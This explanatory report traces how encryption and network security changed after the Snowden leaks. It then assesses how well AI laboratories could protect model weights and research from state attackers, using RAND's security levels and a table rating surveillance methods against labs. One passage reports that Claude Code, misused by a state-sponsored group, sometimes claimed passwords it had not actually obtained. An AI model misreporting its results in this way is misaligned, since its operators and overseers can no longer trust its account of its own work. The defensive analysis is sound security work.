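Many of the operations in the leaked files worked because a company sent data unencrypted or trusted every computer on its internal network. The large American companies have since changed both practices. These changes made cable taps much less productive, but did less against intruders who steal a company's keys or take over its administrators' accounts. Chinese hackers later stole a key from Microsoft and took over administrators' accounts at American phone carriers.

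### The links between data centers

Google approved a plan to encrypt the cables between its data centers in 2012, before the leaks, and sped it up in June 2013 after the first stories about PRISM, according to Press Herald (2013). By March 2014 it was encrypting every Gmail message on these cables. Yahoo promised in November 2013 to encrypt traffic between its data centers and finished on 31 March 2014, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo fully encrypts traffic between data centers* (2014). Microsoft announced a wider plan in December 2013. By the end of 2014, it planned to encrypt traffic to and from its customers, traffic between its data centers, and stored data, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's immediate plans against NSA 'threat'* (2013).

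This encryption defeats a tap like MUSCULAR, but the company still holds the keys and decrypts the data at each end. HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying* pointed out that the encryption would not stop agencies from spying on individual Google users or free the company from having to obey court orders.

Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had written a program in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming mail for information American intelligence officials wanted. The New York Times reported that a secret court order had required the search. Yahoo called the Reuters article misleading. If the reports are right, the government could again search Yahoo customers' mail in bulk about a year after the company encrypted its cables, this time with the company's help.

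### HTTPS becomes the default

The connections between users and websites were another large source of plain text. *Security at the Mercy of Advertising* (Soltani, 2014) cited an NSA slide listing 444,743 address books collected from Yahoo, 105,068 from Hotmail and 33,697 from Gmail. Gmail encrypted its webmail by default, but Yahoo did not yet do so. The two services had roughly the same number of users, so size cannot explain why the NSA collected 13 times as many address books from Yahoo. The location of the taps may explain part of the difference.

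In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, declared mass surveillance a technical attack that its designs should resist. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) argues that a well-meaning eavesdropper and a criminal do the same things to the traffic, so the eavesdropper's motive should not affect a protocol's design. The aim was to make surveillance more expensive or easier to detect, without promising to make it impossible. The IETF cannot require anyone to use its standards.

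Websites need a certificate to use HTTPS, and the cost and inconvenience of getting one had kept many from using it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free certificates automatically in 2015. It now serves more than 700 million websites, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Google also began to rank encrypted sites higher in its search results.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent by about 2020. In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30 percent to around 80 percent, and the share in the United States is close to 95 percent, according to ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt. The two browsers have different users and may count differently, but in both, most of the growth came within about five years.

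The switch to HTTPS took away the unencrypted cookies that MUTANT BROTH stored and that QUANTUM used to recognize its targets, and it stopped most forged replies. But an attacker needs only one unencrypted page. If one page in 50 is unencrypted, somebody who loads 50 pages a day gives an attacker one chance a day on average. In 2023 Citizen Lab found that someone had used this gap against Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician. When he visited certain sites without HTTPS, equipment on the network redirected his phone to a site that tried to install spyware.

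Since October 2026, Chrome's default setting has been to ask all users for permission before making an insecure connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). The default excludes addresses on private networks, where certificates are hard to get, so an intruder inside an office network may still be able to forge pages.

### Forged certificates

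In 2011 an intruder obtained false certificates from the Dutch company DigiNotar. According to APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026), these certificates allowed man-in-the-middle attacks on services such as Gmail.

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to expose forged certificates, and published the standard in June 2013, the month of the first Snowden stories. The authority that issues a certificate submits it to public logs, and the browser rejects a new certificate without signed proof that a log has received it. Chrome has required this proof for all new certificates since 2018. A company can search the logs for certificates it never requested. An agency can still use a forged certificate for a short time, but it has to leave a public record that could expose the operation.

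Certificate authorities' own keys remain a weak point. In October 2026 a researcher reported that somebody had compromised the private keys for eight of eMudhra's certificates. Anyone with those keys could sign certificates for other companies' sites. Chrome blocked the keys without requiring users to update or restart their browsers, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

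### Recorded traffic

An agency can also record encrypted traffic and wait for a way to read it. In the older form of HTTPS, the browser usually chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's permanent public key. Anyone who later obtained the matching private key could read every recorded connection. In 2013 the FBI demanded the private key of Lavabit, a small email service that Snowden used, and the owner shut the service down.

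Forward secrecy creates a new key for each connection and uses the server's permanent key only to prove the server's identity, so someone who steals the permanent key cannot decrypt old recordings. Phone networks lacked this protection when GCHQ was collecting SIM keys. TLS 1.3, the version of the web's encryption protocol that the IETF completed in 2018, dropped the older method that let a stolen permanent key decrypt recorded traffic. It also encrypts more of the opening exchange between browser and server. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) describes this added encryption as a fairly direct result of the leaks.

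An eavesdropper can still see which internet addresses exchange data, how much and when. The website's name is often visible too, because the browser sends it unencrypted when it looks up the site's address and again when it opens the connection. The IETF has designed encryption for both steps, but not every site and network uses it.

Forward secrecy depends on the mathematics that produces the temporary keys, and in December 2026 the NSA gave people reason to doubt some of it. On 2 December it urged owners of national security systems to switch at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers, because of a discovery by AI companies that it did not describe. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He relied mainly on a list of algorithms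 to look for, which included these curves but not larger ones or RSA, an older method.

Hurst was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026). The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred a larger curve and RSA, so he would have expected such a list even without a new attack. A day later, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, one of the 256-bit curves. Google had joined seven other companies in a statement urging the same switch, so it probably knew what the discovery was. Its decision makes Valsorda's reading more likely.

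*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quoted American officials as saying the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reported that British officials also saw no immediate threat. But these curves have protected most of the web's forward-secret connections for years. If Valsorda is right, an agency that kept recordings of them may eventually read some. How many depends partly on whether it has to repeat the attack for each connection's key, which nobody has said publicly.

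An NSA backdoor in P-256 would not explain the warning well. Valsorda thinks the problem also affects Curve25519, which the NSA did not design and which the IETF adopted partly because people distrusted the government's curves.

### Networks that do not trust their own offices

At Belgacom, GCHQ first broke into engineers' computers, then spent months moving toward the core routers. Many companies made this kind of movement easy by putting a firewall around the office network and trusting anyone inside it.

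Google began to abandon this arrangement before the Snowden leaks. Chinese hackers had broken into its network in 2009, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. Its replacement, BeyondCorp, which it described publicly in 2014, treats a computer in the office like one in a café. Each request to an internal program goes through a gateway that checks three things:

- who the employee is;
- whether the computer is one that Google manages and keeps up to date;
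- whether this employee may use this program from this computer.

An intruder who takes over one machine in the building therefore gains only the access its user has, though that may be all the intruder needs if the user is an administrator.

Google also began requiring hardware security keys in early 2017. The employee plugs in a small device, which signs a message containing the address of the site requesting the login. A fake login page has the wrong address, so the signature it receives does not work on the real site. In July 2018 Google said that no one had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since the change. This is the company's own claim, but the mechanism makes it believable. Like any second proof of identity, the key does little against an implant on the employee's computer.

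Companies also began to warn users they believed a state was targeting. Google started in 2012, and Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo and Microsoft followed in 2015. Microsoft announced its policy after Reuters, which was preparing an article, asked about hacked Hotmail accounts. Microsoft had not told Tibetan and Uighur leaders that it suspected the Chinese government of reading their mail. A warning can prompt a person to replace a phone or protect an account, but companies can warn only about attacks they detect.

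### End-to-end encryption and locked phones

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages cannot read them. WhatsApp, which had a billion users, finished introducing this encryption in April 2016. Someone who taps the company's cables, hacks its servers or serves it with a court order cannot get readable messages, but they may still learn who wrote to whom and when.

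In September 2014 Apple began encrypting most of the data on its phones with a key that depended on the owner's passcode, so it could no longer extract that data for the police. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would help agents guess the passcode of a dead terrorist's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case when an outside firm got into the phone.

Apple kept the keys to most customers' online backups and did not offer end-to-end encryption for them until December 2022. In February 2025 it withdrew that option in Britain after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

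Phones and computers still have flaws that an agency can exploit, as the CIA did to read messages before the apps encrypted them. Companies now look for such flaws more actively. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days in its own and other companies' software. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that a hacking campaign Google had exposed, which used 11 zero-days, was a Western government's counterterrorism operation. Some Google employees objected to the decision to publish, which deprived a friendly government of its exploits.

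### What the agencies lost

James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said in April 2016 that Snowden's leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. The figure came from the NSA, which did not publish the forecast behind it. The estimate measured how quickly people adopted encryption, not how much intelligence the agencies lost, although Clapper also said the effect on collection was profound.

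In Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?*, Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, says officials would privately call technology companies' reduced cooperation the biggest effect of the leaks. He was guessing what officials would say, and his client benefits from the claim that the leaks changed things.

Collection probably shifted from cables toward companies and devices. The number of foreigners the government targeted under Section 702, the law behind PRISM, rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024, according to its annual reports. Encryption gave the agencies a reason to collect more from companies, but the number could also have grown because more people used American services. It also includes some collection from cables.

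The shift toward hacking devices began well before the reforms, as the rapid growth in TAO's implants up to 2011 shows. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the IETF retrospective, describes the shift as going around strong encryption instead of through it. No comparable figures exist for later years, so it is impossible to say how much the reforms accelerated the shift.

The technical work helped, according to that retrospective. Most email traveled between mail servers as plain text in 2013, but more than 90 percent of it was encrypted by 2023. Schneier, who contributed to the retrospective, credits engineers with making the internet safer but doubts that the NSA has become any less aggressive. Encryption limits what the agency can read from a tapped connection, but engineers had no control over which operations it was allowed to attempt.

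### The thefts at Microsoft and the phone carriers

When a user logs into Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token, a signed statement of who the user is. The mail server accepts the token in place of the password. In May 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began forging tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made Microsoft's servers accept it for business and government accounts too.

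The group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. HTTPS and encrypted cables did not protect the mail, because the servers delivered it to the hackers as if they were its owners. Security keys did not help either, because the forged tokens let the hackers skip the login. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June because it paid extra for detailed logs, which many other customers did not have.

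A government review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company should have retired the key in 2021, and still did not know how the group had obtained it. As with Gemalto's SIM cards, customers had relied on a supplier to protect keys that they could not check or replace themselves.

The other campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, became public in the fall of 2024. Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon. They collected a very large number of call records, listened to some politicians' conversations and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A White House official said one administrator's account had given access to more than 100,000 routers. Cisco found the hackers had mostly used stolen passwords, although in at least one case they exploited a several-year-old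 flaw in its equipment.

In 2012 an NSA analyst had recommended much the same route, from the administrator's password to the phone company's routers. The reforms at Google and WhatsApp protected the content of encrypted messages, but not ordinary calls and texts, which carriers can access, or the records of who called whom. In December 2024 American cybersecurity officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted apps. The FBI, which had complained about such encryption for years, gave similar advice but still wanted companies to be able to comply with court orders.

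### Why the companies did it

Money was an important motive for improving security. In August 2013 ITIF, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in foreign sales over three years. Some customers did leave. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, partly because of the surveillance. Engadget wrote that Microsoft particularly wanted to convince governments and businesses outside the United States that its products were safe. Public comparisons added pressure. EFF published a table showing which companies had adopted each of five kinds of encryption, and Yahoo earned its fifth checkmark in April 2014.

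Google had approved its plan for data-center encryption before the leaks, so public relations cannot have been its only motive. Its engineers also seem to have been sincerely angry about the NSA's smiley face. Microsoft's objection was narrower. In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Smith (2013) wanted governments to use "legal process rather than technological brute force". He was defending Microsoft's position between the government and Microsoft's customers, and he accepted that the government could still lawfully demand their data.

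The companies were slower to give up their own access to customers' data. Google scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements until 2017 and still does not encrypt ordinary Gmail end to end. Doing so would make it harder to filter spam and search old mail. Stephen Farrell, who also contributed to the retrospective, observed that engineers were much less annoyed by their own employers' legal but invasive data collection. The main exception is WhatsApp, whose owner, Facebook, let it encrypt a billion people's messages so that the company could not read them, even though Facebook made its money from advertising.

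## How well AI laboratories are protected against states

After 2013, technology companies worked mainly to protect their customers' messages. AI laboratories also have research that a state might want, some of it brief enough to explain in a conversation. The public evidence suggests that the leading laboratories could stop most criminals but not a state that made them a priority.

### What there is to steal

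Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and those of a leading model can fill terabytes. In its 2024 study of how to protect them, RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. They still need computers to run it and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The company can't monitor or restrict what they do with the copy.

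Algorithmic insights are the research knowledge of how to train a strong model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals a training method, rather than the weights of one model, can use it to improve every model they build afterwards, provided they have enough chips, data and engineers.

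Laboratories also have unreleased models, because they test models before selling access to them and may keep some for their own use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI takes over more research, a laboratory's best models will produce more value inside the company than through sales to customers. A rival state would then have to steal the most valuable model, because it could not buy access.

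### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at AI companies, and the others included six government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups that range from software exploits to bribery and military takeover. They required evidence that someone had used a method in the real world, or experts' word that it was likely or already in secret use. The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker:

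| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable state, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

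The NSA's leaked budget allows a rough check of RAND's estimates. The agency requested 1,870 staff positions for its GENIE hacking project for 2013, so one OC5 operation at full size would have occupied more than half the project's staff for years. That fits RAND's view that even the most capable states run only a handful of these operations. RAND also estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At full size, 100 of these would need 10,000 people, over five times GENIE's staff. The estimate may still be right, because the figures in the table are upper limits and a state can use several agencies.

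Each security level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number, and includes everything the lower levels require:

- **SL3** keeps the weights in a few closely controlled places and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It adds a program to detect disloyal employees and requires two independent layers of security.
- **SL4** requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. It requires four independent layers.
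- **SL5** puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except where the company needs them to serve customers. Nobody enters unsupervised, and hardware and software come only from the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers. It requires eight independent layers.

The limit on output protects model weights because they are large. At one megabit per second, copying one terabyte would take about 93 days. The limit does little to protect a new training method, because a page describing it could be copied in a fraction of a second.

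RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued about whether output limits work, and whether a laboratory must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. They may have disagreed partly because they had seen different evidence. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

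### Protecting ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. Most also apply to model weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of an employee in conversation. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

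The main defense is to divide the research so that few people know all of it. At the second of the five levels, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments, and the fourth separates them with encryption and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Measures at the fifth include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields, so these rules could slow their work.

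Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielding against radio emissions were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential. Intelligence officers may overestimate how often others use their own methods, but they also know much more about those methods.

### What the laboratories claim

When Anthropic introduced stricter protection for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, its safety policy listed the attackers that its security should stop, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, and states that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new chain of exploits. This standard is roughly SL3 with weaker protection against insiders. Anthropic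 rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the list shows only what the company claimed in 2025.

Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended security levels from RAND's scale, including roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. It did not state which level the company had reached.

Outside estimates, which are informed guesses rather than audits, put the leading laboratories at about SL2 to SL3. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, placed its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, working toward SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already have many of the basic protections for insights.

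Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, provide indirect evidence that SL4 is still some way off. They asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, two years after RAND had called it the next strategic step. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, which suggests that the group did not expect better security at companies to be enough. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to laboratories and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the paper discloses.

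### The SL5 Standard

In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of a standard for SL5. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to. The contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's hacking unit and later its cybersecurity work.

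The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Research would take place on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models and run only code the laboratory had tested and signed. Physical limits on each enclave's connection would stop the weights from leaving quickly even if every other defense failed. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one would not expose it.

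Several parts of the plan may not work. The authors do not know whether:

- a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help;
- anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned;
- long-distance links can withstand a state even with two encryption devices.

If the links are not safe enough, laboratories would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model at several sites. Today's AI chips are not secure enough either. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack.

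The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, and OpenAI, according to the draft, expects automated researchers by 2028. That leaves little time, so the protection could arrive after the models it is meant to protect.

### Known breaches

RAND mentioned one or two permanent leaks of leading models, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given the models to outsiders, so the leaks provide little evidence of how secure a laboratory's internal network is.

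In 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. At Google, the engineer Linwei Ding copied hundreds of confidential files about AI chips and data centers to a personal account while he had undisclosed ties to Chinese companies. Pasting the material into a notes program and saving it as PDFs helped him avoid detection. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

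In April 2026 unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that the company had withheld from the general public because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic said it was investigating a report that they had got in through an outside vendor. Unauthorized use is less serious than theft of the weights, because the company can cut it off. But the case shows that outsiders can still reach an unreleased model if partners and vendors have access to it.

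A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, American agencies issued an advisory about malicious distillation by China-based AI companies. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) cites this distillation among the threats to the industry.

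No state is known to have copied the weights of a laboratory's best model in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that it has not happened, since Belgacom took about two years to notice GCHQ's intrusion.

### AI and the search for software flaws

AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws in software. In a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them, for an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave selected companies access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

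Attackers use AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code program against about 30 organizations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results. Even so, the AI did the kind of skilled work that limited how many implants the NSA could use in 2011.

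It is not yet clear whether attackers or defenders gain more. If defenders find hidden flaws much faster than before, an agency's stock of zero-days will lose its value sooner. But a fix helps only once people install it, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Companies that update everything quickly will probably gain, while owners of neglected routers and firewalls will probably lose. Gekker and colleagues add that AI-written code can spread new flaws faster.

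### The NSA as partner and attacker

Gekker and colleagues conclude that laboratories face threats from states that no company can handle alone. They want governments to share secret intelligence about attackers. In the United States, some of that intelligence would come from the NSA. On 8 December 2026 the agency said it was working with AI laboratories against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people".

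In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, but the deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

The conflict is clearest in cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, describes rules the NSA had proposed to AI companies. People doing sensitive cryptography work would need security clearances, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA might see any important code-breaking discovery first. The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request.

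The NSA's statement of 8 December appeared to respond to these reports, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend* (2026). The agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". DiMolfetta points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that it did not say whether it had asked for the pause.

Giving the government a first look makes sense defensively, because publishing a way to break common encryption before people can replace it would help every attacker. But the delay would also let the NSA read traffic that everyone else still believed was safe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, who had criticized Gemalto's quick inquiry in 2015, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and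 expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the same research.

RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign attacker. RAND warned that model weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic cyber or physical operations. An American laboratory that asks the NSA for help has to decide how much to show it. Laboratories in other countries don't have that choice, and the American rule on economic espionage would not stop the NSA from copying their models for national security purposes.

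## Which of the revealed methods would work against an AI laboratory

To steal from an AI laboratory, an agency with the NSA's or GCHQ's abilities would need only a route to something valuable and a way to get it out. Some of the routes in the leaked files are much harder to use than they were in 2013, others have hardly changed, and attacks through software suppliers have probably become easier.

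The table rates how much each method would help a top agency against a leading laboratory today, whose security outside estimates put at about SL2 to SL3. "Strong" means the method would probably yield a foothold or useful information, "partial" means it would work only in some conditions, and "weak" means ordinary defenses now stop most of it. Even a strong method might not be enough on its own to take a model's weights.

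| Method | What it would reach in a laboratory | Main defense | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link tapping | Traffic between data centers and offices | Encryption on every link | Weak |
| Targeting administrators | Passwords, network maps, code, internal messages | Security keys, approval by a second person, fewer people with access | Strong |
| Browser injection | One employee's computer | HTTPS and an up-to-date browser | Weak |
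| Supplier compromise | Software libraries, cloud services, contractors' accounts | Checking outside code, limiting suppliers' access | Strong |
| Altered hardware | Servers, network equipment, disks, cables | Signed firmware, inspection, several suppliers | Partial |
| Weakened encryption | Recorded traffic and some login systems | Two unrelated encryption systems, newer algorithms | Partial |
| Stockpiled flaws | Almost any connected computer or phone | Fast updates, less software, independent layers of defense | Strong |

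### How RAND uses the NSA and CIA cases

Several of the real cases that RAND cites involve the NSA or the CIA. It uses EternalBlue and Vault 7 as evidence that agencies keep unpublished exploits for common products, and Dual_EC and Crypto AG as examples of deliberately weakened encryption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add the Equation Group's conference CD and the equipment that the NSA intercepted on its way to Syria.

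These cases prove that the methods exist, but they are weaker evidence of whether a laboratory could stop them. RAND asked its experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, about SL1. The experts also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it could not reach them alone. Their scores would therefore overstate the risk to a better-protected laboratory. RAND also noted an opposite bias, because public cases leave out undiscovered or undisclosed attacks.

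### Administrators, suppliers and stockpiled flaws

The attackers who breached LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, used an approach similar to that of the NSA analyst who hunted administrators. According to RAND, they got into an employee's personal computer through a flaw in a media program, more than two years after a fix became available. They recorded the employee's keystrokes and used a captured password to reach sensitive company material.

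A laboratory can make such a password much less useful. At RAND's SL3, at least two people would have to approve changes to sensitive code, and no more than 20 people could copy the weights. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so an intruder with several employees' accounts could not put one into effect overnight. RAND was particularly worried about emergency accounts, which can bypass all of these controls and sometimes belong to non-technical staff, for example in the legal department.

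These rules protect weights much better than they protect research. A researcher can use a model without seeing its weights, but has to read the code and experimental results to do the job. An intruder who takes over the researcher's computer can read the code and results too.

An attacker can get around a laboratory's own defenses by going through its suppliers. Hackers who tampered with software from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management tools, reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency. In 2022 a hacking group that included teenagers broke into Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies, through one of Okta's vendors. RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 companies. China obtained designs for the F-35 fighter by starting with less secure contractors, according to a talk by Ladish, a former member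 of Anthropic's security team (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, 2024).

AI software is also vulnerable because it depends on a great deal of outside code. In December 2022 someone replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, with a malicious copy that stole data from the computers that installed it. RAND doubted that popular AI platforms would pass a strict security review. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could carry out some attacks through software suppliers, but that weak attackers would find it much harder to alter hardware.

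Stockpiled zero-days are most dangerous in large numbers. According to RAND, a second layer of defense or a monitoring program may well stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker who has 50 can also attack the monitoring program.

This is why RAND wants several independent layers of security. If each of four layers failed one time in five, and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail together about once in 600 attempts (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). But one flaw in an operating system can defeat every layer that runs on it. The rating could fall if AI tools for finding flaws shrink the agencies' stocks of them.

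### Hardware and encryption

Some altered hardware has become cheap. The NSA's catalog priced its COTTONMOUTH-I USB plug at about $20,300, and RAND found a cable on open sale for $180 that can give an attacker remote control of a computer. Signed firmware blocks many of the other implants in the catalog, but RAND described a particularly large gap in firmware checks for network cards and AI chips. A laboratory that buys thousands of servers cannot take them all apart to look for implants.

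An implant in one server does not automatically give the agency access to the others, and if the network is isolated, the agency also needs a radio link or a person to get the collected data out. Altered hardware would probably be most useful in offices and network equipment, and much less useful in a closely guarded data center.

RAND considered planting backdoors in common encryption extremely difficult for anyone without great influence over standards or technology, and thought the NSA's own record was mixed. A laboratory can also encrypt a link twice with unrelated systems. The rating would be "weak" if not for the NSA's December 2026 warning about encryption. The discovery behind that warning may let an agency read traffic it has already recorded between a laboratory's sites. Any weights in those recordings would lose much of their value when better models appear, but a training method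 could stay useful for longer.

### What replaced taps and injected pages

Encryption has left few opportunities for taps like MUSCULAR and browser attacks like QUANTUM. However, a tap can still show when two sites exchange unusually large amounts of data, which might reveal a training run.

Attackers can now go through the target's phone instead. In June 2023 Kaspersky, the security firm that had exposed the Equation Group, disclosed that somebody had been infecting its employees' iPhones, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which took over the phone without the owner touching anything. They used four zero-days, according to The Record's *Spyware attack chain used previously unknown iPhone hardware feature, report says*.

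The attackers also got past a memory protection built into Apple's chip by using an undocumented hardware feature, which Kaspersky (2023) suggested may have been meant for testing or debugging. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the campaign had lasted about four years. The victims included dozens of senior employees, according to SecurityWeek's *Mysterious Apple SoC Feature Exploited to Hack Kaspersky Employee iPhones*. The total is very uncertain. Schneier (2024), in *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days*, quotes an estimate of "dozens if not thousands" of phones.

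Kaspersky found the attack by monitoring traffic on its Wi-Fi network for mobile devices (Paganini, 2023, *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature*). Even an exceptionally good exploit has to send out the data it collects. Kaspersky also found that the implant disappeared when a phone restarted, so the attackers apparently had to infect some phones repeatedly (Schneier, 2023, *Operation Triangulation*). Each new infection gave the company another chance to notice the attack.

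The Russian government blamed the United States and alleged that Apple had cooperated, which Apple denied. Russian officials offered no evidence that the NSA was responsible. BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature* quotes Kaspersky researcher Boris Larin as saying that the company could not "conclusively attribute" the attack to any known group. The case is very good evidence that a well-funded attacker can get into a company whose business is catching such attackers, but it isn't evidence of what the NSA did.

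An intruder who got into a senior AI researcher's phone could read private messages and use the microphone to listen to conversations about unpublished work. The phone would not normally hold a leading model's weights, and RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) bans phones from the area around the machines that store them.

### How long it takes to copy a model

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to copy it. The last column does the same for a 10-gigabyte email archive:

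| Speed | 1 terabyte of weights | 10 gigabytes of email |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 9 days |

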